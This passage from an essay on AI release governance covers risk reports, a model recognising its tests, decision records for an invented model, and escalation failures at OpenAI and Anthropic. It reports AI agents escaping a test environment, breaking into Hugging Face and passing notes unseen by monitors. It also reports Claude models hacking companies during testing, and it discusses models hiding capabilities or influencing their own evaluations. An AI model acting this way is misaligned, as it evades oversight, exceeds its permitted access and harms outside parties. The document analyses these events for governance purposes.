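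Anthropic is fairly open about what could be wrong with its argument. For the threat from misaligned models, it lists four limitations:

- The models might be better at hiding what they can do than the company believes.
- Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.
- They might recognise tests more often than the company believes.
- Some forms of misalignment that appear only in certain situations might be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

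These limitations begin on page 67, after about 40 pages of argument. Each could weaken several earlier claims, so a director who stops before page 67 would read the conclusions without the best reasons to doubt them.

Anthropic claims that a severe, general misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". It supports this with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained these models, and its alignment tests. Two of the arguments support only "somewhat unlikely", and the other two support "unlikely", so whether the conclusion follows depends on how independent the arguments are.

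Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts with even odds that such a misalignment exists, and that each of four arguments would by itself cut the probability to 25%, dividing the odds by three. If all four are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 81, or a probability of about 1.2%. If two of them turn out to be worthless, the probability is 10%. If all four rest on the same evidence, it is still 25%.

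The four arguments probably overlap. The company's confidence in its earlier models must depend partly on alignment tests of those models, and both could be unreliable if a model can recognise tests. "Very unlikely" may still be right, but a director should ask the drafters how much of the argument would hold if the models had recognised most of the tests.

A report can also get facts wrong. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 11 months in conversations with contractors, and it downgraded a verdict in its first Risk Report, from February. Constantin reported in The Next Web that the gap covered 133 million exchanges. The executives who approved the February report had therefore relied on an incomplete account of the safeguards. Clearer writing could not have helped them, because the company hadn't yet noticed the gap, and finding it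 required someone to check whether the filters were running.

Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports at first, but he welcomed the August one because Anthropic had volunteered alarming information. METR accepted the conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low, though it disputed how close the company was to its own threshold. The report therefore did a good job of giving outside experts something to check. It is less likely to work as well for a director who has only one evening to read it.

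### When models help produce the evidence

Unlike NASA's seals, a frontier model might behave differently when it is being inspected. It may also have helped to write the tests, grade the answers or summarise the results.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* warns about both problems. Version 3.4 describes AI as a technology that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Anthropic expects that by the time AI can automate or greatly speed up AI research, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and also be good at deception. It recommends that developers then consider carefully whether "much of the key evidence is suspect".

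The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, shows that this had already begun in a small way. Staff under time pressure had used the model to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own evaluation, though it didn't think the risk was significant with Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that an early version often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour, but did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

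An executive who was told "The outside tester found no serious problems" could easily misread that result as a clean one. The statement would be accurate, but "The outside tester could not reach a conclusion" would lead to a different discussion. Anthropic also published a separate report on the risk of sabotage because its assessments of the model's abilities left so much to judgment.

The August Risk Report includes about two pages of comments by Claude, Anthropic's own model, on the company's assessment of misalignment risk. These comments may be useful, because a model can find gaps that people missed in an argument. But if the models were misaligned in the way the assessment considers, their approval would be very weak evidence that the assessment is right. A director should treat any flaw Claude points out as worth checking, but should not count its agreement as independent support.

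Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. If it refused all help from AI, most of the logs would go unread, because human staff could not read that much.

A reasonable compromise is for people to recheck a random sample. Suppose a model grades 10,000 test sessions as harmless, and staff recheck 100 of them and agree every time. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Heron, up to 3% of the grades, or 300 sessions, could still be wrong. If staff recheck 1,000 sessions and find no errors, the upper limit falls to about 30 sessions. An executive can decide whether the extra checking is worth doing only if they know from the briefing that a model did the grading.

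### A one-page briefing

The example below is for the release of Heron, the invented coding model, to vetted customers. All the figures are invented too.

| What the executive needs to know | Heron |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to release Heron to 40 vetted security firms on 1 March |
| Main reason to refuse | Our longest test lasted 8 hours. Customers will run tasks for up to 5 days, which is 15 times longer, and we have no results for tasks of that length. |
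| Worst realistic outcome | A criminal uses a customer's account to break into browsers used by millions of people |
| Chance of that outcome | Unlikely (1% to 4% in the first 90 days). Five staff made this estimate separately, and it is not a measured rate. |
| Best evidence for release | The filters stopped 388 of 400 attacks by expert testers. The other 12 got through. |
| Could Heron tell it was being tested? | It mentioned a test in 9% of sessions, and may have noticed in others without mentioning it |
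| What AI did | An older model graded 10,000 sessions. Staff rechecked 300 and found 6 wrong grades, so about 200 of the 10,000 may be wrong. |
| Are the safeguards running? | An engineer from outside the project checked every type of account on 24 February. All filters were on. |
| What got worse since the last briefing | The chance of harm was 1% to 2% in January. We raised it after two new attacks succeeded. |
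| Recommendation | Release, with an 8-hour limit on tasks until longer tests are complete |
| Who disagrees | One adviser would wait three weeks for the longer tests. The adviser wrote this line and will attend the meeting. |
| What would reverse the decision | Any confirmed break-in using Heron, or a filter that stays off for more than an hour |

The main reason to refuse comes near the top because Columbia's engineers put theirs at the bottom. It includes the ratio between real use and the tests, so the executive doesn't have to calculate it. The probability's range appears beside it, as in the format that worked best for Wintle's readers. An adviser who disagrees writes the objection personally, because Thiokol's managers replaced their engineers' objection with a recommendation to launch.

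The one-page summary leaves out most of the technical evidence, so it could mislead in the same way as NASA's slides. A fuller comparison of the alternatives would also need more than one page. Staff should attach the full reports and cite the page that supports each claim, and the meeting should last long enough for the executive to question the people who ran the tests.

A company can easily test whether the page tells directors what they need to know. Before the meeting, staff could give it to two directors separately and ask each for the chance of serious harm, the main reason to refuse and the name of anyone who disagrees. If one director puts the chance of serious harm at "about 3%" and the other at "practically zero", staff should rewrite the page before anyone uses it to make a decision.

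## Whether the record must compare the options

The one-page briefing for Heron, the invented coding model, supports a single plan, which is to release it to vetted security firms with a limit on how long tasks can run. A chief executive could agree that this plan is safe enough and still not know whether another would be better. Many records of AI decisions have the same gap. Staff can show that a plan is acceptable by describing it and comparing it with a standard, but to show that it was the best available, they also have to describe the other plans and judge them all in the same way.

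Suppose Heron's developer could release the model to everyone now, release it in stages starting with vetted customers, or delay for three months while engineers improve the filters. Staff estimate the chance that each option leads to a catastrophe within a year, and score its benefits in units. The figures in this example are invented.

| Option | Chance of catastrophe, in 10,000 | Benefit, in units |
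|---|---|---|
| Full release | 3 | 100 |
| Staged release | 0.8 | 60 |
| Delay | 0.5 | 45 |

The company has set a risk limit of 1 in 10,000, and it counts each 1 in 10,000 of risk as a cost of 20 units. A record could accurately state that staged release has a risk of 0.8 in 10,000, which is below the limit. But readers would not learn from that record that delay was also below the limit and would have cut the risk by more than a third.

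The main developers' policies don't require them to compare the options. Anthropic can weigh benefits against risks for one plan without considering another. In the example, the benefits outweigh the risks for all three options, so any of them would pass. At OpenAI, if the safety advisers find the first plan's safeguards sufficient, nobody has to ask whether a better plan existed.

### How NASA compares options

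*Risk-Informed Decision Making; Application to the Technology Development Alternative Selection* describes two parts of NASA's risk management. "Risk-informed decision making" helps the agency choose an option before it commits to a programme, and "continuous risk management" deals with the risks of carrying out that option. NASA used to count only the second as risk management. Frontier developers' reports are mostly of the second kind, since they track threats and safeguards for models that the company has already decided to build.

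NASA's older risk management handbook (NASA, 2023) divides the choice into three parts: identify the alternatives, analyse the risks of each, and select one. The method is meant for large decisions that set a project's direction. The *NASA Risk-Informed Decision Making Handbook* (Dezfuli, Stamatelatos and colleagues, 2010) offered it as guidance to adapt, not as a fixed procedure.

In the current edition of the *NASA Risk Management Handbook*, Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues (2024) work through a fictional example about delivering a nuclear power plant to the surface of another planet. They set the objectives and decide how to measure them before listing any alternatives, which is sensible because a team that already has a favourite could otherwise pick criteria to suit it. They then drop the infeasible alternatives and analyse the rest for the chance of mission success, the chance of a radiological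 release, cost and time to launch. They recommend an alternative and document the rationale only after comparing the results.

The comparison uses "risk-normalized" values, so that an option doesn't rank higher just because its estimate is optimistic. Managers decide how much risk of falling short they will tolerate, and staff compare what each option offers at that level. Suppose two rockets each have an expected cost of $500 million, but one is a familiar design and the other is new. The familiar rocket has a 10% chance of costing more than $550 million, and the new one has a 10% chance of costing more than $900 million. At that level of risk, the familiar rocket is $350 million cheaper. Heron's developer should make a similar adjustment, because its estimate for delay depends on filters that nobody has built yet.

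In another of the handbook's examples, engineers are dealing with a rocket engine that might burn unstably. They compare faster work on preventing the problem, a switch to an engine with different propellants, and taking no action. Heron's developer left out the equivalent of no action, which is never releasing the model. That option has no risk and no benefit, so it would probably rank below the developer's other three options, but a reader should be able to see that someone considered it.

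A comparison on this scale takes months, and an AI company choosing between release plans may have only weeks. The company can use fewer criteria and rougher estimates, but it shouldn't combine the criteria into one score too early, because a large benefit could then hide an unacceptable danger. Ziosi and colleagues find it especially unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should make a frontier model unacceptable overall, so the company would have to decide this before it sees the results.

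### What goes in the record

Software teams have a much shorter format, the architecture decision record, which the programmer Michael Nygard proposed in a 2011 blog post, *Documenting Architecture Decisions*. Each record is a page or two long and is stored with the code. It gives the context, the decision, its status and its consequences, including the bad ones. Nygard was thinking of people who join a project later. If they don't know the reasons for a decision, they can only accept or change it blindly. When a team reverses a decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded.

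Nygard's format had no separate section for rejected options, but later templates such as MADR added one, with the pros and cons of each. AI developers need that section more than most software teams do, because they can't always reverse a bad choice. They also need a place for dissent. Heron's record might look like this:

| Part | What Heron's record contains |
|---|---|
| Options | Full release, staged release, a three-month delay, no release |
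| Criteria | Risk of no more than 1 in 10,000. Among the options that pass, the greatest benefit after subtracting 20 units for each 1 in 10,000 of risk. |
| Evidence for each | Full release: attacks on the filters by expert testers, and an estimate of how many criminals would sign up. Staged release: the same attacks, and checks on the first customers. Delay: the engineers' forecast of how well the new filters will work. No release: none needed. |
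| Reasons for rejection | Full release is over the limit. Delay gives up 15 units of benefit to avoid risk worth 6. No release gives up all the benefit. |
| Dissent | One adviser prefers delay. If staff have underestimated the risk of staged release by more than a fifth, it is over the limit. |
| Conditions for reopening | A confirmed break-in using Heron, a new estimate above 1 in 10,000, or new filters arriving so early that waiting for them would cost less than 6 units |

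The reasons for rejecting an option should be specific enough that a reviewer could later find them wrong. If the record said only that delay was "impractical", a reviewer could not check it. Because the record puts the loss from delay at 15 units, a reviewer can check in six months whether customers gained that much from the early release.

The conditions for reopening a decision include good news as well as bad. Companies naturally review a decision after an accident, but they could easily miss when a safer option becomes cheap. The record should also name the person who watches for each condition.

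A team could still make the comparison useless by listing its preferred option beside two that nobody would choose. The simplest protection is to have the adviser who prefers delay write the case for delay. The chief executive then compares the best version of each plan, and the adviser can't complain later that the record misrepresented the case for delay.

### Four rules, different choices

Most of the argument is likely to be about the criteria, because people can agree on every number and still choose differently. Suppose that rivals' models already impose a risk of 4 in 10,000. Four common rules then give these results:

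| Rule | Full release | Staged release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute threshold: risk must be no more than 1 | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| Marginal risk: the model must add less than the 4 that rivals impose | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Net benefit: benefit minus the cost of risk | 40 | 44, the best | 35 |
| As low as reasonably practicable: reduce risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | Refused | Refused | Chosen |

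An absolute threshold is the easiest rule to check, and a company can't use large benefits to justify exceeding it. OpenAI used to have such a threshold, having said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). It has since changed its framework and dropped the labels "low" and "medium", saying they had played no operational part in its work. It can now release models with High capability once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. That phrase could mean reducing the risk below some level or reducing it as far as possible, and the framework gives no number that would settle which. Some experts praised the clearer risk categories, while others raised concerns about the change.

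A threshold treats all risks below it alike, so it gives Heron's developer no reason to prefer a risk of 0.5 to one of 0.8. It can also discourage honesty about whether a model has reached it. GovAI point out that Anthropic's old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher capability threshold, because reaching one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

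Uncertainty makes the line harder to apply. The EU's code calls for developers to allow a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that this margin should cover possibilities such as tests that underestimate a model, later gains in capability, and safeguards that people get around. If Heron's developer allowed a margin of 30%, its working limit would be 0.7, and delay would be the only option that met it.

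Net benefit takes account of everything that the threshold ignores, but the result depends heavily on the weight given to risk. At 20 units, staged release beats full release by 44 to 40. At 18 units, full release beats staged release by 46 to 45.6. Above 50 units, delay is the best option. An executive given a comparison based on net benefit should therefore ask how the figure of 20 was chosen. It implies that a catastrophe would do 200,000 units of harm, or 2,000 times the benefit of full release. Whether that is reasonable depends on what counts as a catastrophe, and two sensible people could easily differ by a factor of ten.

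"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, comes from British safety law. In a 1949 case about a miner killed when part of an underground road collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer could leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice involved would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The modern rule has three bands of risk: those that nobody can justify, those that people must reduce where reasonably practicable, and those low enough to accept without further work.

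Full release falls in the top band because it is over the limit. Staged release is in the middle band, so the developer has to consider how much benefit it would lose by reducing the risk further. Delay would cut the risk by 0.3, which is worth 6 units, but would give up 15 units of benefit, or 2.5 times the gain. If the developer must accept losses of up to three times the gain, it has to delay.

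The choice of multiple matters as much here as the price of risk does for net benefit. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, Britain's safety regulator suggested a multiple of up to three for risks to workers, and of two to ten for risks to the public, depending on how high the risk was. Heron's developer could choose staged release if the multiple were two, but would have to wait if it were three or more.

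ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) is especially useful for decision records because a developer applying it must describe a safer option and explain why it did or did not choose it. A plan can pass a threshold or marginal-risk test without anyone comparing it with another option. Under ALARP, though, it is hard to know when to stop comparing, since a developer can nearly always reduce risk a little by waiting another month. Staff have to continue until the next delay would be too burdensome for the amount of risk it removes, or until the risk falls into the lowest band.

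### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

The marginal-risk rule in the example is loose. Full release passes because the added risk of 3 is less than the existing risk of 4, even though the total would rise to 7. The two companies' policies are stricter, in different ways.

| | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | OpenAI's framework, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When rivals' risk counts | Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards |
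| What the company may then do | Go ahead, if it explains why the benefits justify the risks | Lower the safeguards it requires in that area |
| Limit on total risk | None | The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm |
| Comparison with rivals' safeguards | Must match or exceed them in some cases | Must stay more protective than the other developer |
| What it must disclose | Significant absolute risks, and an analysis of competitors | The change itself, and information to support the claim of being more protective |

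OpenAI's conditions would make full release of Heron hard to defend, because a rise in the total from 4 to 7 is plainly meaningful. Staged release would raise the total to 4.8, and OpenAI would have to judge whether an increase of a fifth is meaningful, since the framework doesn't define the word. The requirement to remain more protective than the other developer would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards a great deal if that developer has almost none.

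Rivals can also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its advisers judge whether safeguards are good enough, they consider, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework asks for a public acknowledgement when OpenAI lowers its required safeguards because of a rival, but not when rivals' models make an adviser more willing to accept a borderline case. Rivals have less influence on how OpenAI classifies a model. For biological and chemical weapons, for example, it measures High capability by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's recent release doesn't reduce the measured risk of OpenAI's next model.

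Anthropic relies more on candour and on approval by its board and its trust. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total. Its policy defines a marginal-risk argument as one that takes into account "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" could matter a lot, because if a rival would release a dangerous model only because Anthropic had released one, that risk was avoidable and Anthropic shouldn't count it in the baseline.

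An appendix adds three commitments that depend on competitors. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, the ones that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
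- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, though it won't necessarily delay.

These could soon matter, since Anthropic thinks it may be close to having such a model. But a single careless competitor would release Anthropic from its commitment to match the others, and the company expects it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. It also promises to strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

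When nobody can tell what competitors are doing, Anthropic's current policy leaves weaker safeguards in place, whereas its earlier policies would have kept strong ones. GovAI traces the change through several versions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, in which case Anthropic would press the US government to act. Under both versions, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and needed a reason to weaken them. It now starts from weaker ones and adds more if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

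### Does comparison with rivals drive a race?

The main argument against using marginal risk to justify a release is that every developer can do the same. Suppose Heron's full release raises the total risk from 4 to 7. A second company then finds that its model would add 6, which is less than 7, so it releases too and the total reaches 13. Each company added less risk than already existed, but together they more than tripled the total. Each release also makes the next one easier to justify, because it raises the total that the next one is compared with.

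A company that needs to argue that it adds little risk has a reason to understate that risk. GovAI warns that if Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and relied on its escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that the increase in risk was small "even when it wasn't". GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything like a Risk Report in return.

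Anthropic replies that holding back on its own may not make anyone safer, because less careful developers would set the pace of AI development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Whether the reply is right depends on how much risk moves elsewhere. Suppose Heron's developer never releases the model and its customers turn to a rival with weaker filters, which raises the rivals' risk from 4 to 5. The total is then 5, compared with 4.8 after a staged release, so holding back is slightly worse. If the rivals' risk rises only to 4.3, holding back is safer. The reply is a much weaker defense of full release, because the company would have to show that withholding Heron would push the rivals' risk above 7.

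It also leaves out the effect of a pause on other people. GovAI argue that a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal of serious risk and could have spurred action on the collective problem. Anthropic paused some of its own training soon after OpenAI did, which is a little evidence that rivals don't always speed up when one company holds back. But Anthropic had security incidents of its own by then, so it may not have been following OpenAI's example.

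GovAI's first reaction was "rather negative", but it eventually sided with Anthropic because it thought an honest account of the company's constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. That is a good reason to prefer the new policy to the old one, but it doesn't show that rivals' behaviour justified any particular release. To show that, the decision record would need an estimate, with supporting evidence, of how much riskier rivals' models would become if the company held back. If staff can't produce that estimate, the company should judge its options by the risk each one adds.

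## Whether escalation rules hold under commercial pressure

A rule about who must approve a release is easy to follow until a launch date or a rival gives the company a reason not to wait. This has happened publicly several times since 2022. Much of the evidence comes from former employees, testimony in a lawsuit and the companies' own accounts of their failures, so some of it is second-hand and some comes from people with a stake in the outcome.

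### Bing in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that once a model reached agreed capability thresholds, the board had to review it before its first release or use in a product. Staff prepared documents on how the companies had identified, measured and managed the risks, and Microsoft later separately reviewed the finished product.

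Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told the *New York Times* that the safety board rarely seemed to slow anything down. In the NZ Herald's reprint, he said that in 2022 Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of its search engine, Bing, in India. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which neither company had yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. The board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new version more widely.

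Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, replied that the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model. He added that a predecessor of the safety board had approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 technology in early 2023. But another version of the article, copied by The Lowdown Blog (2024), says that Shaw "initially" denied the claims, which suggests that the denial was not Microsoft's final response.

If Kokotajlo's account is right, the rule failed first when Microsoft skipped the review and again when the board let it go ahead anyway. The second failure is more serious, because a company that can ignore a review without consequences has little reason to wait for the next one. Microsoft could have made a good argument to the board that a small test in one country is a sensible way to find problems before a full launch, but that argument doesn't justify leaving the board out.

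OpenAI seems to have had its own doubts about Bing. According to Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing's bizarre AI responses*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI warned Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4. So the warning probably reached Microsoft, which launched the product anyway.

### What OpenAI's directors heard

OpenAI's board of directors is separate from the safety board and depended on the chief executive, Sam Altman, to report what the safety board had approved. The Indian test was one of the warning signs that led the directors to fire Altman in November 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Altman reportedly had not told them about the test, though OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations, according to Windows Central.

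The directors said publicly that they dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with them. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), an essay on a personal website, adds that they complained of "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at the company. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to dismiss him, said in 2024 that Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation, but that after years of this "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". OpenAI did not reply to Fortune's (2024) request for comment.

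More detail emerged in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go before the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether that was true, she answered "No", according to TechYes. She had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, and then sent the model through the safety board anyway, according to AI Directory.

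Tasha McCauley, another former director, gave a similar account of a model called GPT-4 Turbo. According to Sarkari Forms, she said it launched in India, so this account may mix up two events. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review, which conflicts with Murati's evidence if this was the model she described. The testimony therefore better supports the claim that Altman misreported the lawyers' view than the claim that a model went unreviewed.

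There are reasons to be cautious about this evidence. Musk owns a competing AI company, and his lawyers used the former colleagues' testimony to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Murati called her own criticism "completely management related". Altman testified that he was trustworthy, but when a lawyer asked him about always telling the truth, he replied that "there are some times in my life when I did not", according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). The jury sided with Altman, and Musk plans to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). But the case concerned whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle what the directors heard about safety approvals.

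David Schizer, a governance expert whom Musk's side paid to testify, argued that a board can't accept a false statement about a safety review even if the model turns out to be safe, the Piedmont Exedra reported. His argument seems right regardless of who hired him, because directors who tolerate one false statement can't know which later ones to believe.

The directors had the power to remove Altman, and they used it. Within five days, 745 of about 770 employees had threatened to resign, and Altman was back with a new board. The following month, OpenAI published its first safety framework, which let executives make decisions and the board reverse them (Tong, *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*). Directors can only reverse decisions they know about, and they will also remember what happened to the last board that confronted the chief executive. One easy improvement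 would be for the safety reviewers to send each signed approval straight to the directors, so that they don't have to rely on someone else's description of it.

### OpenAI in the summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to get information they needed for a task. It is hard to say that anyone bypassed a reviewer in this case, because OpenAI's framework dealt mainly with deployment and the main model involved was for research only.

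OpenAI acknowledged that it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards during the test. According to Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, OpenAI's own report also showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing. The agents had been passing notes to one another for months beforehand. Escalation usually starts when a staff member notices a problem, and in this case nobody noticed in time.

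OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered for the company, "For AI, you should expect the unexpected." Constantin reported that by 7 August the new monitoring covered all of Astra's work with tools. OpenAI announced the rewrite of its *Preparedness Framework* 11 days later. The early changes made the rules stricter, although rewriting safety rules just as a model approaches the highest danger level invites suspicion. OpenAI didn't need any outsider's agreement to make these changes, and it could loosen the rules in the same way.

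*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president in July and that its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. The *Financial Times* then reported that, at the end of that month, the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The report described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. OpenAI answered, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

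The newspaper's account and OpenAI's are more alike than they sound. In both, senior staff are in charge of separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and nobody appears to have lost a job. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI adds that these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. The newspaper has not withdrawn its report. Constantin's article, which was first published without OpenAI's side, argued that no single team now has a complete view of the risks.

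Whether that matters depends on Jain's role. A model might look slightly worrying in biology, cybersecurity and its ability to improve itself, and each specialist might reasonably decide that their own result doesn't need to go higher. Somebody has to see all three results and have time to consider them together. The reorganisation may have done little harm if Jain does this, but if the reports reach Jain only as separate summaries, OpenAI has lost that combined review, and nobody could tell from its organisation chart.

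### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic changed its rule openly and gave its reasons. Until February 2026 its policy implied that it would stop training or deploying models if it could not keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low. Version 3, published on 24 February, removed that promise. Anthropic gave three reasons:

- Thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.
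- Governments had moved slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- The safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had called the highest standard of protection against theft "currently not possible".

The third reason explains why the old promise had become hard to keep, but it is a weaker reason for dropping it. The promise not to go ahead without a safeguard was meant for the situation where the company couldn't build one, and it required the company to stop. Anthropic's better argument is that stopping alone would let less careful developers take the lead.

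The ambiguity of the thresholds isn't a clear reason for the change either. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it had applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, and it could have continued to do so.

Anthropic's old policy required it to write an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risks if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. By early 2026 the company was finding it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could do this. The new policy replaced that threshold with the higher one for dramatic acceleration, and GovAI notes that Anthropic no longer commits to writing such a case. The facts fit both Anthropic's account of the change, as honesty before the hardest levels arrive, and a sceptic's view that the company removed a requirement shortly before it might have had to meet it.

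Some critics said that Anthropic had made the promise look more binding than it was. The promise was conditional, with an escape clause that at first covered only extreme emergencies and later also covered cases where rivals lacked equivalent safeguards. But many readers took it as firm, and Anthropic did not correct them. Some people now trust the company's other commitments less. Others argue that the original promise was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

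GovAI was less alarmed than many critics, partly because it had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. It also noted that the company had not lowered any existing safeguard. But it wanted more firm commitments in return, such as a minimum budget or staff for safety goals, or a board vote before releasing any model above a certain level of capability. GovAI was unsure whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet even the modest commitments it had kept.

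Later in 2026, Anthropic paused some training and the general release of its new advanced models, though no promise required it to. But Anthropic's leaders wanted these pauses, and a commitment matters most when a company's leaders don't want to stop.

### Safeguards that were off inside the companies

Two GovAI researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, made a broader complaint at a Washington briefing on 29 September, which Fortune reported in October. Chan said that models inside AI companies often haven't had much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this was potentially a factor in some recent incidents, though he didn't name one. He also suspected that the tests companies publish don't represent how people use the models.

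OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted to particular cases. Besides OpenAI's test, Gioino reports that Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during testing while running without the monitoring and filters that Anthropic uses on its public versions. These admissions show that the problem exists but not how common it is, and nobody outside the two AI companies can count how many internal runs had their safeguards on.

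Testers can have a legitimate reason to switch some safeguards off. If Heron, the invented coding model, refuses every request to attack a browser, testers will learn that its refusals work but not whether it could carry out the attack, so they need a version that tries. Removing the refusals and the monitoring together is a mistake, and so is removing either without making the test environment harder to escape. Someone outside the test team could approve each exception, with an end date, much as American agencies must record waivers of their AI rules.

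OpenAI's newer rule requires the same filters for staff use as for public use, which addresses part of the criticism. The rule wouldn't cover the testing that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The safety of that testing depends more on containment and the new monitoring.

### When the work did stop

Failures are easier to find than successes, because lawsuits and break-ins expose them. When a reviewer quietly persuades a team to wait a month, there may be nothing for a journalist to report. Still, there are several public cases in which a concern changed what a company did.

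| Case | What prompted the action | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A new GPT model, during Murati's time at OpenAI | Murati doubted Altman's statement and asked a company lawyer | The model went through the Deployment Safety Board |
| Claude, May 2025 | Anthropic could no longer rule out a dangerous level of capability | It activated stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse |
| Astra, August 2026 | Early tests suggested that the model might be at the Critical level | OpenAI slowed development before it was certain |
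| OpenAI's frontier training, summer and September 2026 | AI agents got past their controls | OpenAI paused training twice |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI had concerns about the model's safety | OpenAI did not release it |

The 2025 case is good evidence that a written rule can get a safeguard built. Anthropic credits its policy with making safeguards a requirement for launch, and it developed better filters to comply. But the rule didn't ensure that the filters ran everywhere. They were off for some contractors for 11 months without anyone noticing.

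Murati's check is the only case in the table where one person's doubt about a colleague's statement clearly affected the result. She was a senior executive who could question the company's lawyer directly. A junior engineer who heard the same statement from the chief executive would probably have believed it, or at least kept quiet. The other cases began with a test result or an accident, which is much harder for a manager to dismiss than an employee's worry.

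### Whether staff can send bad news upward

Anthropic's policy has most of the usual protections, including anonymous reporting, wide access to Risk Reports and a way to reach the board without going through the Responsible Scaling Officer. Bypassing the officer matters because the officer approves the decisions staff may want to complain about. Anonymity is harder to guarantee. If only three people ran a test, a manager who receives an anonymous complaint about it can probably guess who wrote it.

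Wide access to reports helps because only one person needs to speak up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five employees notice a flaw in Heron's safeguards report, and each has a 30% chance of raising it. The chance that at least one does is about 83%. If a colleague's dismissal frightens them and each person's chance falls to 10%, the chance that anyone speaks up falls to about 41%. The company would then need 17 people to notice the flaw to restore the original 83% chance. Even this is optimistic, because the calculation treats their decisions as independent, and frightened colleagues tend to keep quiet together.

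OpenAI had an anonymous "integrity hotline" by 2024, but under its exit paperwork, departing employees who criticised the company could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign and was prepared to give up about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. After Vox revealed the terms, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares and would drop the clause. Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" that he had not known about it. A hotline is unlikely to reassure someone who expects to lose that much money for criticising the company after leaving.

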